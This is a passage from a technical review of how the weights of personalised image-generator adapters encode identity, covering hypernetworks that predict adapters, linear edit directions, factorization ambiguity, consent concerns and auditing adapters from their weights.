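Inversion still runs an optimisation for every photograph. The alternative is to train a second network, a hypernetwork, to output the adapter from a photograph. HyperDreamBooth, an early example from 2023, predicted a small set of weights and then needed a short round of fine-tuning.

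Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffLoRA*, removed the second step. They trained 100,000 adapters on synthetic pictures of real faces, compressed each one nearly 300-fold, and taught a diffusion model to generate the compressed adapters from a reference photograph. Producing a new adapter took 20 seconds, compared with 1,052 seconds for DreamBooth with LoRA, and face similarity was higher (43.3 versus 39.6 on a scale of 100). *HyperNet Fields* (2024) needed no collection of finished adapters. It trained its network to follow the course of a DreamBooth run, so a single query gives the weights from the end of the run.

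ByteDance's *HyperLoRA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the later system closest to w2w. It also writes an adapter as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with 128 for each LoRA matrix. The researchers trained the directions and the network that predicts their weights together on 4.4 million portraits, without first training individual adapters. This took 16 A100s about ten days, roughly as much computing as 65,000 DreamBooth runs at 220 seconds each. Processing a new face then takes about a second.

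HyperLoRA deals with memorisation by splitting the adapter in two. One part learns clothing and background from pictures with blurred faces, so that the other can learn mainly about the person. The resulting space shares several properties with w2w's. Mixing two adapters blends two people, and averaging the coefficients from several photographs of one person improves the likeness. Subtracting a photograph's adapter from the adapter for a version edited to make the person older gives an age slider that works on other faces. Li and colleagues, like Dravid and colleagues, say that good results on unseen faces require training data that covers enough different faces.

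Shrestha and colleagues at Samsung guard against memorisation more simply, by penalising the norm of the predicted adapter. Like early stopping, this keeps the model close to where it started. The penalty limits how far the weights move, whereas w2w limits the directions in which they can move. Without the penalty, the images resembled the photograph more but followed the prompt much less.

Results are mixed on whether prediction now matches fine-tuning for faces. On 100 celebrity portraits, Shrestha and colleagues' adapters scored 0.250 on face recognition, below DreamBooth's 0.356, although they scored higher on general image similarity. In *LoFA*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a face similarity of 0.548 for their network, against 0.488 for an hour of DreamBooth. The network first predicts which of the base model's weights will change noticeably and then predicts the full adapter,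 in 3.7 seconds. Their reimplementation of DiffLoRA scored only 0.461, below DreamBooth despite DiffLoRA's reported win over it, but they trained it on about 3,000 faces and not on 100,000 adapters. The papers use different base models and face-recognition networks, and their main comparisons leave out w2w, so the scores don't show which method is best.

By 2026, researchers had brought direct prediction to newer generators, at least for styles. In *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*, Duan and Chen (2026) train a network to predict a style adapter from one or more pictures, for three recent models including FLUX.2. They train on pairs of images that share a style but differ in content, partly so that the network doesn't copy the people in the reference.

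Many current generators don't need an adapter for each person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) trains a separate LoRA per person only for open-weight models such as FLUX.2. Systems such as GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 5 Pro receive a reference photograph with the prompt. Someone who just wants a picture of a friend on a beach therefore doesn't need inversion. But unlike a reference photograph, w2w provides a set of coordinates for the person that one can save, measure and edit.

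### Misuse and consent

A method that makes an editable model of anyone from one photograph can be used to impersonate or harass people. Dravid and colleagues address this risk in one sentence, where they acknowledge that their work could enable "malicious manipulation of real human identities" and hope that people will use it for creative work and to make models safer.

Grävinghoff and colleagues left inversion out of their own system, but point out that adding it would let a user smoothly change a real person's apparent age or gender while keeping the person recognisable. That consistency makes fake personas easy to produce in bulk. They also object to some of the attributes themselves. Several CelebA labels record an annotator's opinion, and fitting a direction to one lets users edit somebody's face according to that opinion. They argue that an adapter of a real person should require that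 person's prior consent.

That standard would also apply to the w2w dataset, which both papers use, if its adapters resemble real people closely enough to count as adapters of them. Grävinghoff and colleagues describe the dataset's identities as synthetic, and the training images are synthetic. But each set of images is based on a photograph of a real celebrity, and neither paper reports asking any of the 9,256 people for permission.

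A consent rule would also be easier to apply to websites that host adapters than to individuals. The websites could require proof of consent before publishing an adapter, but someone who runs a one-minute inversion at home doesn't have to publish the result. Generators that work from a reference photograph create no adapter to regulate.

Technical defences have a similar gap. *IDDM* (2026) addresses the risk that a stranger could collect generated pictures that people post of themselves and use face recognition to identify them. It alters the personalisation process so that the images no longer reveal who the person is. The user or a trusted service has to apply this change while making the model, so it protects people who personalise a generator with their own photographs but not people whose photographs someone else has taken from the web.

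## What the linear structure shows about model weights

The edits described earlier support the claim that an attribute such as a beard corresponds to a direction in w2w space. Projecting an adapter onto that direction predicts whether the person has a beard, without generating a picture, and adding the direction to the adapter gives the person a beard. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* therefore calls the space "interpretable".

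A classifier that predicts beards from the weights could do well by picking up anything correlated with them, such as being male. Changing the weights and checking the effect in the images is a stronger test.

A direction that predicts an attribute well from model weights may still edit that attribute badly, because the least-squares formula divides the average difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance. Suppose models of bearded and clean-shaven people differ on average by 10 units in a coordinate with variance 100, and by 1 unit in a coordinate with variance 1. The edit direction is then proportional to (0.1, 1), so the edit moves mostly along the second coordinate, although the two groups differ mostly in the first. Only checking the edited images can confirm that the direction works for editing.

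Even a direction that passes both tests doesn't explain how the network draws a beard. w2w compares thousands of networks and finds how their weights differ when their subjects differ. It doesn't study the computation inside a single network to find which parts respond to a prompt and how each step contributes to the picture. A beard direction has 99,648 entries spread over 64 matrices, and the fit doesn't identify which entries matter or what they do. The base model could already draw beards before fine-tuning, so the direction probably describes how to call on an existing ability. One could learn more about the mechanism by applying the direction in only some layers and seeing what changes in the picture.

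### Dogs and cars

Dravid and colleagues repeated the construction with adapters for 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car, and report that the linear properties carry over. The dog adapters are for a new subject, but they modify the same layers of the same kind of generator.

With so few models, a classifier's fit to its own training data is not evidence of structure. In a space of at least 119 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 120 points however they are labelled, barring special arrangements such as three points on one line. Even labelling the breeds by whether their names have an even number of letters could produce a perfect classifier. This is much less of a problem for the face data, where a least-squares fit using 1,000 coordinates to random labels on 65,000 adapters would explain only about 1.5% of the labels' variance.

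The evidence for dogs and cars is therefore the edited images. A direction fitted to meaningless labels would not be expected to produce a recognisable change in a dog, so an edit that changes the intended attribute indicates real structure. But these edits are likely to be more entangled than those for faces, because there are so few counterexamples to separate, say, a breed's size from the shape of its muzzle.

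Grävinghoff and colleagues had the same difficulty with faces, because each of their compressed codes had about 14 times as many numbers as there were adapters to fit. The directions they fitted match the training labels exactly, but many other directions would too. They therefore relied on edited images and on scores for held-out adapters, although duplicate people in the split inflate those scores.

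### Many factor pairs, one update

w2w flattens the LoRA factors $B$ and $A$ into a vector, but the network uses only their product. At rank one, multiplying $B$ by any nonzero number $c$ and dividing $A$ by it leaves the product unchanged. With $c = -1$, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-3&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\12&4\end{pmatrix}$$

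The flattened vectors (2, 4, 3, 1) and (−2, −4, −3, −1) point in opposite directions, but the two adapters generate identical images. The average of the vectors is zero, which gives an adapter that does nothing. This factorization ambiguity grows with the rank $r$, because any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$ gives an equivalent pair $(BG,\, G^{-1}A)$. Each weight matrix therefore has one free number at rank one and 64 at rank eight.

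Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, measured how much this matters. They trained 3,900 rank-4 adapters on CelebA celebrities, each from a different random start and with randomly chosen training settings. They then trained networks to predict five attributes of the celebrity from the adapter alone. One of these, GL-net, first shrinks the factors with learned matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ and then multiplies them together, so that $G$ cancels:

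$$(\Phi B G)(G^{-1} A \Psi) = \Phi B A \Psi$$

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity before the data reaches the network. It uses singular value decomposition to rewrite each update as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. These pieces depend only on the product $BA$, apart from a choice of sign that the method fixes by convention, and a transformer takes them as input. Han and colleagues tested the method on 10,177 rank-8 adapters, one for each person in CelebA, and predicted all 40 attributes.

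| Network | Input | Accuracy, five attributes (Putterman and colleagues) | AUROC, 40 attributes (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Flattened $B$ and $A$ | 72.4% | 51.6% |
| Plain network | Strengths of the pieces of $BA$ | 77.3% | – |
| Plain network | All entries of $BA$ | 89.1% | – |
| GL-net | $B$ and $A$, multiplied after shrinking | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| W2T | Pieces of $BA$ | – | 89.6% |

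AUROC is the chance that the network ranks an adapter with the attribute above one without it, so 51.6% is barely better than guessing. The 72.4% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common answer can score well above 50% when the labels are uneven. When Han and colleagues gave their transformer the flattened factors, its scores fell to near those of the plain networks, so the gain comes mainly from removing the ambiguity rather than from a better network.

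Putterman and colleagues also proved that a large enough plain network can approximate any function of the product when given the flattened factors. But learning to do so from a few thousand examples is difficult. When they trained one to predict how well each model's images match their prompts, it fitted the training adapters closely but did about as badly on new ones as always guessing the average.

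Han and colleagues also provide evidence that was missing for w2w by showing that one can read attributes from the weights of a model of someone who wasn't in the training set. Their dataset has only one adapter per person, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets.

### Why flattening works in w2w

If flattened adapter factors are hard to read, w2w's linear directions need an explanation. Rank one helps because it leaves only one arbitrary scale per matrix, or 64 per adapter. But if the signs of those scales varied arbitrarily between adapters, that alone would be enough to make a linear classifier fail.

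LoRA training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. If two runs use the same images and noise but one starts from $A_0$ and the other from $-A_0$, the two models are identical at first because the product $BA$ is zero in both. Flipping the sign of $A$ flips the gradient for $B$, and flipping the sign of $B$ flips the gradient for $A$, so each update in one run is the exact opposite of the update in the other. The runs end at $(B, A)$ and $(-B, -A)$, which have the same product and therefore generate the same person.

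A linear classifier gives these two adapters opposite scores, before any constant is added. If each run drew its own random start, with $A_0$ and $-A_0$ equally likely, every face, bearded or not, would be as likely to score $s$ as $-s$. The classifier's expected AUROC on new adapters would be exactly 50%. Blending adapters along a straight line would fail too, because the factors of two adapters with opposite signs would partly cancel.

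Linear directions and straight-line blends both work in w2w, which suggests that the runs had a common starting point. The simplest explanation is a training script that reuses one random seed, but this is conjecture because the release page for *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* doesn't mention seeds.

A shared initialization $A_0$ would also help explain why the space is so nearly linear. If $A$ stays close to $A_0$ during training, the update is approximately $BA_0$, which is linear in $B$. Averaging two flattened adapters then approximately averages their updates.

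If this explanation is right, the coordinates of w2w space depend partly on an arbitrary random seed. Repeating the construction with another seed might give equally good beard edits, but the numbers for "beard" would differ. The released classifiers also might not correctly classify a face adapter trained with a different seed, even if the base model and other settings match. Inversion avoids this problem because it searches within the space from the start.

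### Noise and a nonlinear alternative

Grävinghoff and colleagues asked what a nonlinear representation adds to w2w's linear one. They split each adapter into 312 pieces of 320 numbers, then trained one transformer to encode each piece as 256 numbers and another to reconstruct the weights from these codes. The codes are only about 20% smaller than the adapters, so the encoding is meant more to reorganise the weights than to compress them.

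The codes offered little advantage for editing. A baldness direction fitted to the codes and one fitted to the raw weights produced much the same gradual hair loss. Reconstruction also visibly changes each face before any edit. Encoding and decoding an adapter once changed its images by an LPIPS of 0.23, and nine more rounds raised that only to 0.36. w2w avoids this change because it edits the weights directly.

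The codes were much better at withstanding random noise. Grävinghoff and colleagues added noise to every number in an adapter or its code, scaled to a fraction of the standard deviation in that space:

| Noise, as a fraction of the standard deviation | Added to raw weights | Added to codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mostly recognisable, with some detail lost | Almost unchanged |
| 0.75 | Most faces replaced by textures | Clearly recognisable |
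| 1.0 | No faces left | Distorted or different faces |

They conclude that raw weight space contains valid adapters only "within a narrow band around each trained adapter". Edits in w2w move a model much further than this and still produce a face, because they stay within w2w space. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so about 90% of its squared length lies outside even the first 10,000 principal components. That part takes the adapter out of w2w space, into regions where no training run ended.

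w2w's random samples and Grävinghoff and colleagues' own blends of raw weights also move well away from the trained adapters, yet they give valid faces. The band is narrow in most directions but wide in the directions along which real adapters differ.

The comparison between codes and raw weights is uneven because the decoder learned to output weights that look like real adapters, so it probably removes much of the most damaging noise. A closer comparison would add noise to the raw weights and then project them back onto w2w space, which would remove most of the noise. Without that test, the results don't show how much of the robustness requires a nonlinear model.

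The autoencoder can also handle adapters of different ranks, which w2w's PCA can't do directly. A version trained on both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters reconstructed recognisable people from each, though its LPIPS on rank-1 adapters rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Grävinghoff and colleagues tested only human faces, so it is unclear whether their codes would work for the dog adapters.

### Is there one subspace for every task?

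w2w found its subspace among models with one kind of subject, one base model and one training recipe. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make a far broader claim. They propose that networks with the same architecture tend to use a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or random start. Their evidence covers more than 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 image classifiers and 50 versions of the language model LLaMA.

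Their method resembles w2w's. For each layer, they stack the weights of all the models, subtract an average, and keep the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. But w2w treats a whole adapter as one vector, whereas Kaushik and colleagues look for a small set of directions that can build the rows or columns of a layer's matrices. Two matrices can share the same column directions and still be at right angles as flattened vectors:

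$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every column in both matrices is a multiple of (1, 0), but no entry is nonzero in both. An adapter for a painting style can therefore be orthogonal to w2w space, as Dravid and colleagues found, without contradicting the hypothesis.

Kaushik and colleagues also give a mathematical analysis, which they say doesn't prove universality. It shows when one can reliably estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of models, but whether a small subspace exists remains an empirical question.

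One part of the analysis bears directly on w2w. When fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the network's output is approximately

$$f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\Delta$$

In this approximation, adding two changes to the weights adds their effects on the output, so PCA on the weights also describes how the models' behaviour varies. This plausibly explains why a linear space of weights acts like a linear space of faces, at least for small changes. It can't explain everything, because w2w's edits are large and generating an image takes many denoising steps, each of which depends on the one before.

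Even if the hypothesis is correct, a shared subspace would only show where trained weights lie. Finding out what its directions mean would still require labels and tests like those w2w used for faces.

### Auditing and controlling models

Dravid and colleagues hope that others will use the interpretable space to control models for safety, but they ran no experiments on this. A developer could find the direction for an unwanted concept and move models away from it. Anyone with access to the weights could move them back, so this would be more useful when a company runs the model itself than when people can download it.

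Reading adapters has more evidence behind it. Websites host large numbers of adapters with little or no documentation, and a classifier could screen them from their weights without generating any images. Putterman and colleagues suggest using such classifiers to detect harmful fine-tuning. They didn't test this, but they showed that a good deal about an adapter's training data can be inferred from its weights. In a set of 2,046 image-model adapters, each trained on some of ten types of object, GL-net identified whether each type was in the training data with 90.4% accuracy.

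Training data was harder to infer from the weights of language models. Putterman and colleagues trained 2,000 adapters for a small language model on exam questions from different sources, and their best network predicted whether a given source was included with only 62.5% accuracy. Han and colleagues trained each of 20,000 adapters on a single short text and tried to identify the text's emotions from the adapter's weights. Their AUROC was 61.3%, compared with 89.6% for facial attributes.

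Both groups could predict a language-model adapter's test accuracy almost perfectly. Putterman and colleagues did nearly as well using only the singular values of $BA$, which give the size of the update but not its directions. The adapters differed in learning rate and length of training, which affect both the size of the update and how well the model performs. So the predictions may mostly reflect how hard each adapter was trained, which wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know what it was trained on.

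An auditor would also need a labeled collection of adapters for each concept, preferably made for the same base model. Han and colleagues' classifier transferred between base models, scoring 89.2% on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after training only on adapters for version 1.4, but the two versions are closely related.

Neither group tested adapters whose makers were trying to avoid detection. Evading a linear classifier that takes flattened weights as input, as w2w's do, would be trivial, because reversing the signs of every $B$ and $A$ leaves the images unchanged but reverses the sign of the adapter's contribution to the score. This would not work against a classifier based on the product $BA$, though an adapter trained specifically to fool that classifier might still do so.
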